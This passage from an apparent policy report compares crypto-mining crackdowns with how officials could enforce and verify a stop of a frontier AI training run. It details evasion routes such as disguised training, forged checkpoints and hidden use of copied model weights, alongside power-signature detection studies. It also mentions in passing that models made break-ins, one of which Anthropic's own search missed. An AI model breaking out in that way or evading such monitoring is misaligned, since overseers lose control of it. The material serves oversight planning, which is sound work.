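| Russia | — | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 15.5% |
| Iran | — | 4.6% | 3.1% | 0.1% | — |

The US share more than doubled between April and August 2021, but this exaggerates how many machines had moved there. If China's 46% had vanished, the US share would have risen to 31% without any new US machines. US mining then grew more substantially, by two-thirds between August and January. By December 21 the global hashrate had almost returned to its level before the ban, a recovery that took less than six months and used both relocated Chinese machines and new ones.

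China's reported share of zero in July and August was almost certainly wrong. The Cambridge centre gets its country shares from mining pools, which combine the work of many miners and divide the rewards. Four pools, with about 37% of the network's computing power at the time of the July 2021 update, told the centre where their miners appeared to be connecting from. A miner can hide its location by routing traffic through another country with a virtual private network (VPN). In August 2021 the data placed more than 9% of the world's mining in Ireland and Germany, where the centre knew of no significant mining.

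In September, China's reported share jumped from zero to 22.3%. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thought that many miners had probably carried on behind foreign connections and later felt safe enough to use Chinese ones, since they were unlikely to have found or built so many hidden sites in a month. The global hashrate doesn't depend on miners' reported locations, so it is better evidence that most Chinese mining did stop in June.

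Reported Chinese mining was 30 exahashes per second in September (an exahash is a billion billion guesses). Before the ban, China's 46% share was roughly 70 exahashes per second. Reported mining had therefore recovered to more than two-fifths of its old level within three months of the shutdown.

By the end of October 2025, China ranked third in the world in Bitcoin mining, with a 14% share. Individuals and companies were using cheap electricity and a data center boom in some provinces, according to LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*. Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025) describes a surplus of data center space and names Xinjiang, one of the first provinces to order closures. Sales figures, which miners cannot disguise with a VPN, also suggest a rebound. Canaan, which makes mining machines, earned 30.3% of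 its revenue in China in 2024, up from 2.8% in 2022.

The network had grown to more than 1,000 exahashes per second by then, so China's 14% was about 140, twice what it had before the ban. Newer machines make more guesses with the same electricity, so mining's power use may not have risen above its old level. The ban closed most mines within weeks, but a large industry had still returned within four years.

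### Crackdowns in other countries

Kazakhstan's grid struggled after miners arrived from China. By late 2021 miners were using more than 1.5 gigawatts, and illegal or "grey" operators accounted for two-thirds of that, according to local estimates in bne IntelliNews' *How cryptocurrency mining froze a Kazakh city*. During protests in January 2022, the government shut down the internet for about a week, which interrupted mining. Tully (2022), in *Kazakhstan internet shutdown sheds light on a big Bitcoin mining mystery*, treated the shutdown as a rare chance to see how much mining the country had. Miners need a constant connection to the cryptocurrency's network to earn anything, but a self-contained training run could have continued through the shutdown.

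Kazakhstan's grid operator, KEGOC, then canceled all planned supply to miners from January 24 to 31, according to a memo described in CoinDesk's *Kazakh Crypto Miners Cut Off From Electricity Supply Until End of January* (2022). Neftegaz.RU's *Kazakhstan power operator cuts crypto miners off the grid* reports that the head of an industry association said the cuts had begun a week earlier.

The government sent out mobile teams of energy officials and police to find illegal mines. In three days in February they stopped 34 sites using 202 megawatts, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Alikhan Smailov instructs to take decisive action against grey mining*. Another 106 mines had closed by mid-March, 55 of them voluntarily. CoinDesk (2022) reported that the inspections implicated prominent people, including a brother of the former president. Authorities seized more than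 67,000 pieces of equipment worth about $193 million, according to ForkLog.

Some mining continued with help from power companies. In East Kazakhstan, they secretly supplied mining farms for two years with electricity meant for homes and public facilities, according to Orda.kz's *Authorities Uncover KZT 9 Billion Illegal Power Supply Scheme to Mining Farms*. Investigators compared the amount to the consumption of a city of 50,000 to 70,000 people. A government that relies on utilities to find hidden computing also needs a way to check the utilities.

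Iran has had the least success. In May 2021, after blackouts, it banned mining for four months (Sykes 2021, *Blaming its energy usage, Iran bans crypto mining after widespread blackouts*), and it imposed another ban that winter. Miners hid machines in mosques, schools and businesses to get cheap or free electricity, according to Blockworks' *It’s Over 9,000*.

Iran International's *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown* reported that by early 2025 the state power company, Tavanir, had seized more than 240,000 machines over three years. They had used about 800 megawatts. Estimates in bne IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount* (2025) suggested that three times as many were still running, and Tavanir said customers paid only a tenth of what their electricity cost to produce. That July, a Tavanir official put mining's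 consumption at nearly 2,000 megawatts, about 5% of the national total, according to Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran’s power shortage* (2025). The National's *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (2026) reported that officials were still offering rewards for tips in June 2026. Iranian mining had almost disappeared from the Cambridge data by January 2022, probably in large part because miners had hidden their locations rather than stopped.

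Kosovo announced a ban on cryptocurrency mining on January 4, 2022, during an energy crisis, and police had seized almost 430 machines by January 12. Legal experts doubted that the government had the power to impose the ban, because no law covered mining. Many miners worked in the mostly Serb north, where residents had not paid for electricity since 1999. RFE/RL's *Used To Free Electricity, Kosovo's Bitcoin Miners Are Now Facing Difficult Times* described one miner who kept his machines on an apartment balcony and said he was stopping. Bloomberg's *Kosovo’s Bitcoin Miners Selling Equipment After Government Ban* reported that others sold their equipment or tried to move abroad. Police seized nearly 200 machines in the north in April 2023, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kosovo seizes nearly 200 crypto mining devices in Serb majority north*, so some miners had evidently continued or started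 again.

Kuwait has the clearest figures from before and after a crackdown. In 2025 its electricity ministry said miners were using about 100 homes in the southern area of Al-Wafrah, some of which consumed up to 20 times the normal amount of electricity, according to Reuters' *Kuwait cracks down on cryptocurrency mining amid power crisis* (2025). In late April, officials raided homes and confiscated equipment. Arab Times' *Kuwait saves 15M dinars in energy costs with crypto mining crackdown* (2025) reported that the area's load fell from 85 to 36 megawatts, a drop of about 490 kilowatts per home. The ministry took these measurements within days of the raids, too soon to tell whether miners would return.

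Malaysia's national utility found 13,827 premises where miners were using electricity illegally, and it lost more than $1 billion to such theft between 2020 and August 2025, according to DW.

Russia lets registered companies mine but bans mining in regions that are short of electricity. A ban in Irkutsk from January to March 2025 freed 320 megawatts, and the government then imposed a year-round ban in the south of the region until 2031, according to The Moscow Times' *Irkutsk Bans Cryptocurrency Mining in Region’s South Until 2031* (2025). Year-round bans followed in parts of Buryatia and the Trans-Baikal Territory in April 2026, according to Acsour's *Five-Year Mining Ban in Buryatia and Trans-Baikal Region*. In August the government extended the policy to Moscow and the surrounding region, where an official had estimated that mining could use about one gigawatt, according to The Block's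 *Russian decree bans crypto mining across Moscow region through 2032* (2026). Officials can find legal mines through a national equipment registry that opened in July 2025.

Illegal mines are harder to track. A metering company that looks for signs of mining on the grid counted 18% more mining farms in Irkutsk in January 2025 than a year earlier, according to CryptoRank's *Illegal crypto mining growing in Siberia despite Russian ban*. The figure is for sites rather than electricity use, so small farms may have multiplied while large ones closed. Some of the growth probably came before the ban.

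### How far the comparison holds

A large training run would be easier to stop than a mining industry. Mining machines work independently, so a miner with 1,000 of them can split them among 100 garages and lose almost nothing. The same number of AI chips split that way would be nearly useless for training a frontier model, because even the methods that spread a run over distant sites need large groups of linked chips at each site. The developer also needs specialists who can keep the run going.

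AI hardware is also harder to move than mining machines. In 2020 miners carried their machines from Xinjiang to Sichuan for cheap hydropower, which raised Sichuan's share of Chinese mining from 14.9% at the start of the rainy season to 61.1% at its peak. A mining machine typically weighs about 15 kilograms, while an AI rack weighs more than a tonne and needs liquid cooling.

Even miners lose this flexibility at a large scale. Interfax (2025) cited a report that big mining centers in southern Irkutsk, which used up to 650 megawatts, would have trouble getting grid connections elsewhere. An analyst quoted by ForkLog doubted that large industrial sites could operate secretly. The mines that survived crackdowns by hiding were mostly small or scattered, or had help from a power company.

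Running a copied model is more like mining than training is.

| | Bitcoin mining | Large training run | Running a copied model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest useful installation | One machine, about 3 kilowatts | Thousands of linked chips at each site | Four servers, about 45 kilowatts |
| People needed | One | A specialist team | A few |
| What is left after a power cut | Idle machines | Checkpoints | The weights |
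| Public measure of total activity | Global hashrate | None | None |

Unlike a stopped training run, a closed mine leaves nothing that someone else could use to continue its work. Its owner keeps the bitcoins already earned but must run machines again to earn more. A hidden mine can also be easier to spot than a copied model in use. The average mining home in Kuwait drew more than ten times as much electricity as the four servers would need.

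Inspectors who find a room full of mining machines know what they are for because the machines can do only one job, whereas AI chips have many uses. Nobody publishes a global total for AI training that would fall after a successful stop, as the hashrate did in June 2021.

Politics also made mining easier to ban. In its September notice, China said that mining contributed little to the economy and told officials to distinguish it from cloud computing and big data. Most of the other governments were short of electricity, so closing mines brought an immediate benefit. Officials who stopped a leading AI developer would be acting against a company that the economy and perhaps the military depended on, to prevent a harm that the public might never see. Kazakhstan's crackdown went ahead even though some mine owners were well connected, but none of these governments was trying to stop a national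 champion.

### The first weeks and the following years

The cases suggest that a government can close most large sites within days if it has a list of them and the power companies cooperate. Preparing the list took longer. About four weeks passed between the State Council committee's call for a crackdown and Sichuan's order, more than a quarter of the length of a 100-day training run. To stop a run within days, a government would need to have its list ready beforehand. It would also need a plan for sites with their own power, since Sichuan's order was likely to be less effective against mines that did not buy from the State Grid.

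Crackdowns have a much worse record over several years. Mining returned or continued on a large scale in China and Iran, and smaller operations survived in Kosovo and Kazakhstan. Closures in one country also encouraged mining in others. The AI equivalent would be developers abroad continuing their own training runs, which they could do without the stopped developer's chips.

For a long AI stop, these cases are another reason to worry more about hidden use of an existing model than about a hidden training run. Miners returned wherever electricity was cheap enough to justify the risk. Raising electricity prices, as China did, can help deter miners because electricity is their main running cost. It would do little to deter someone with a copied frontier model, because running it at 45 kilowatts uses only about $65 of electricity a day at $60 per megawatt-hour.

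## Checking that a stop holds

A developer that received a stop order would normally confirm in writing that it had complied. Officials could not rely on that confirmation alone, because even an honest company could be mistaken. Control software might restart a run that engineers believed they had ended, and Anthropic's own search missed one of the four break-ins by its models. A dishonest company could keep training for as long as officials believed it. The AI Kill Switch Act's verification duty would not cover training.

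Officials would have to confirm that the named run has ended, that nobody has restarted it elsewhere, and that any chips still switched on are doing only permitted work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides the problem similarly, into checking that declared work is what the operator says it is, that known data centers do no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centers exist.

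Most methods for checking that a stop holds come from research on treaties between states that distrust each other. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed, Miller and Barnett, 2024) reviews ten of them and sorts them into those that need nothing from the inspected country, those that need its permission, and those that need special hardware. Officials enforcing an order at home have the access that rival states would need to negotiate. But they would still depend on satellite images, electricity records and tips to find a restart at an undeclared site, as they did before the order.

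### What officials can collect

The table gives rough estimates for a site where officials have legal access and a prepared team.

| Evidence | What it can show | How soon | Trade secrets at risk | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler and storage logs | When the run ended and what its chips did next | Hours | Project names, size of experiments | In use |
| Cloud billing records | How many chips each account used | Hours to days | Total computing power | In use |
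| Inspectors | Which racks are off and which cables are unplugged | A day | Layout and equipment | Ready |
| Seals | Whether anyone has reconnected equipment | A day | Almost none | Ready |
| Staff interviews | What the logs leave out | Days | Whatever staff know | Ready |
| Power meters | Whether chips are off; perhaps whether they are training | Hours for total power, months for the rest | Amount and timing of work | Meters in use; recognition of training experimental |
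| Network monitors | How much data moves, and where | Days for volumes, longer for content | Few, if they record only volumes or codes | Volume counters in use; content checks a design |
| Chip-based reporting | Location; eventually the operations performed | Now for location, years for operations | Location and amount of work | Location software in use; secure metering a design |

The scheduler's log should show when the run ended and which jobs its chips received next. Storage records can be used to check the log, because a run that is still going keeps writing checkpoints. The developer keeps both sets of records, so officials should compare them with records it does not control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by readiness and lists cloud providers' usage and billing records as deployable now. But no outside provider bills Google or SpaceX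 for the sites they own, so officials would not have this independent check there.

Officials can also test whether the record of a run is genuine by rerunning random segments of training on trusted chips, a method described by Baker and colleagues. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps and checks whether the result roughly matches the next checkpoint. Rerunning training requires the code, data and weights, which are the company's most valuable secrets, so the trusted chips should probably stay in the developer's building with no outside connection. An operator might be able to forge checkpoints that pass, and researchers are still working on tests to catch this.

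Inspectors can count racks and confirm that the power disconnects are open, but they cannot tell by looking what a running chip is computing. Barnett and colleagues give both periodic inspections and continuous monitoring of data centers their top grade for readiness. A crew switching off racks by hand could attach numbered seals as it went, so that inspectors would not have to stay in the room. Anyone can break a seal, so inspectors or cameras have to keep checking them. Ansari argues that equipment that reveals tampering, as in nuclear inspections, is a more realistic standard than tamper-proof equipment.

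Interviews and whistleblower programs could provide some assurance with little preparation, according to Baker and colleagues, but they work less well if a small, loyal group is hiding something. Officials could question a scheduler engineer, a storage administrator and a building technician separately, then compare their answers with the logs. Lying to federal investigators is a crime in the United States. To protect trade secrets, the questions should cover computing jobs, machines and dates rather than training methods.

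### Network monitors and reports from the chips

Ordinary counters on the outside links could show a transfer large enough to be a checkpoint, but not what the encrypted data contains. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on every outside link that passes on only hashes, short codes calculated from the data. A secure cluster that the verifier trusts would later check the data against those codes without showing the data to inspectors. The design focuses on customers' traffic and does not cover the links between chips, where most of a training run's data travels.

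Location reports could help show that a developer had not moved its chips to a new site, but not what the chips were doing. Nvidia announced software called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 to let customers monitor chips across their data centers. It now requires specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use the software to prove where their chips are, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make location checks mandatory for advanced AI chips. An industry group called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible," but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia had privately told him it could meet them, according to *Media Monitor* (Newsroom America, 2026).

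A secure meter in each chip could count the chip's operations. Nvidia's H100 already has operation counters, but Ansari explains that Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Officials checking compliance with an order signed today would have to rely mainly on logs, people and seals.

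### Recognizing training from power measurements

In April 2026 Ansari noted that nobody had systematically tested whether software could recognize training that an operator was trying to disguise. Researchers have since published several tests.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips report, such as power, temperature and memory use, to detect hidden training. The readings reveal nothing about the weights or data. Training is hard to hide because it takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. However, the operator controls the software that collects the readings and could use it to forge them, so the method needs tamper-resistant hardware that does not yet exist.

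An outside sensor avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200 chip and trained a classifier to distinguish training, inference and other work. But inspectors need access to the hardware, probably continuously.

Both studies gave their classifiers examples of training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) had instead suggested recording the signatures of approved work and investigating anything that does not match. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this idea on an H200. For whole sites, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a power meter and looked for the roughly once-a-second rhythm of synchronized training.

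| Study | Test conditions | Main result | Against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine chip types, up to eight chips at once | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 five-second recordings of one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings of one chip and a small model | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | All 188 hidden episodes detected, typically in 3 seconds |
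| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated site, five-minute windows | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | 27% detected per window; 87% of runs within a day |

These are good results for a young field, and some of the conditions favor officials. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips, which is more relevant to a frontier run than the single-chip cases. Disguising training also slows it, by 28% to 69% for the four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried.

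The test conditions were very different from those at a working frontier site. If each of 100,000 chips had Kimpson's sensor and his false-alarm rate, officials would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to look for alarms that coincided, since a large hidden run should set off thousands together. His method also depends on a recording of the approved work. If the operator secretly trains during the recording, the monitor can miss later training without showing any fault, so inspectors should supervise the recording closely. At the site level, the simulation assumes that power swings reach the meter unchanged, but the batteries and smoothing software described earlier would remove some of them. None of the four studies lists reinforcement learning, which can look like inference, among its workloads.

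### A total shutdown or a selective stop

A total shutdown is the simplest stop to check, because inspectors do not have to work out what the chips are computing. They check that the server circuits draw almost no power and that the seals are intact. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a shutdown as a last resort for states that do not trust chip monitoring. These states would switch off or disconnect their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. But a shutdown also ends every service the site runs for customers. At the rental price used earlier, leaving a one-gigawatt site full of H100s idle would cost about $58 million a day.

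In a selective stop, customer services continue and officials have to check the work on every chip that stays on. Scher and Thiergart are optimistic about matching signatures in chip activity to types of work, because large-scale inference consists of relatively few types. They also point out that chip activity looks much the same whether a model is answering questions about sports or cybersecurity. A power meter therefore cannot distinguish customers' use of a model from forbidden use by the developer's own researchers, so officials would need the access logs.

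Physically separating the equipment could make a selective stop easier to check. The developer would move customer services into a few halls, and inspectors would seal the rest. Technicians would unplug the fast cables between racks in the halls still running. Each rack could go on serving a model, but a conventional training run could not spread beyond one rack. Officials would still have to monitor traffic between racks in case the developer used a training method that works over slow links. This arrangement could be ready within days and would rely mostly on things an inspector can see.

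*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a selective global stop. Existing models could stay in use. New training above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and training between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than about 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until secure chip-based monitoring was ready.

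### If 5% of the power is unaccounted for

If officials allow a selective stop at a one-gigawatt site and can match 95% of its power to permitted work, 50 megawatts remain unexplained. That gap would come from not knowing what the power was used for, since a utility's billing meter is usually accurate to within half a percent. Cooling alone can vary by 50 megawatts with the weather, which is a reason to meter the server circuits as well as the substation.

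With the earlier figure of 2.1 kilowatts per Blackwell chip, 50 megawatts would support about 23,800 chips. At 10¹⁵ useful operations per second each, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take

10²⁷ ÷ (23,800 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 4.2 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 490 days.

| | H100 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Chips on 50 megawatts | 36,000 | 24,000 |
| Whole run of 10²⁷ operations | 810 days | 490 days |
| Last tenth of the run | 81 days | 49 days |

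A developer starting from scratch would have to keep the run secret for well over a year. But one whose run was 90% complete when the order arrived could finish on Blackwell chips in 49 days, slightly longer than a provisional order would last under the July FRONTIER text. In small-scale tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective way to disguise the work needed 81% to 93% more computing to reach the same result, which would extend the 49 days to about three months.

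The gap that officials can tolerate therefore depends on how far the run had progressed and what the order forbids. A 5% gap might be acceptable for a few weeks if the run had barely started. It would be much too large for the draft treaty, because the same chips would pass 10²⁴ operations in about 12 hours. It would also be too large for an order forbidding internal use, because 50 megawatts could power about 1,100 copies of a trillion-weight model at 45 kilowatts each.

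### Conditions for restarting

To avoid another open-ended suspension like the one in June 2026, a future order should state what the developer must do, who will test it and how long officials have to decide.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how a treaty limiting AI might end. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties in the paper specifies criteria for ending the treaty completely. Finke explains that conditions which track the danger accurately tend to be harder to verify. A fixed time limit is easy to verify, but it may expire before the danger has passed, and developers can spend the wait preparing to speed up. Scher and colleagues suggest stricter conditions, including a years-long record of success in safety research, but experts could disagree for a long time about whether these had been met. As a compromise, Finke suggests a five-year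 limit, during which a new organization would propose the conditions for relaxing it.

An order against one model can be more specific. If officials stopped a run because the model helped with cyberattacks, they could require a safeguard that passes a named test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could run the test, as it did for Fable 5, while a separate team of cluster engineers certified that the developer had obeyed the stop. The Secretary who signed the order would then use both reports to decide whether the run could restart. Separating the two jobs would make it harder for a developer to use a good test result to get leniency for a breach.

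Before training resumes, officials should compare the checkpoint's digital fingerprint with the one they recorded at the stop. A match shows that the developer is continuing from the sealed copy, not one it trained further in secret. Officials could then remove the seals hall by hall and leave the meters in place for the first few weeks, so they could quickly stop the run again if the new safeguard failed.
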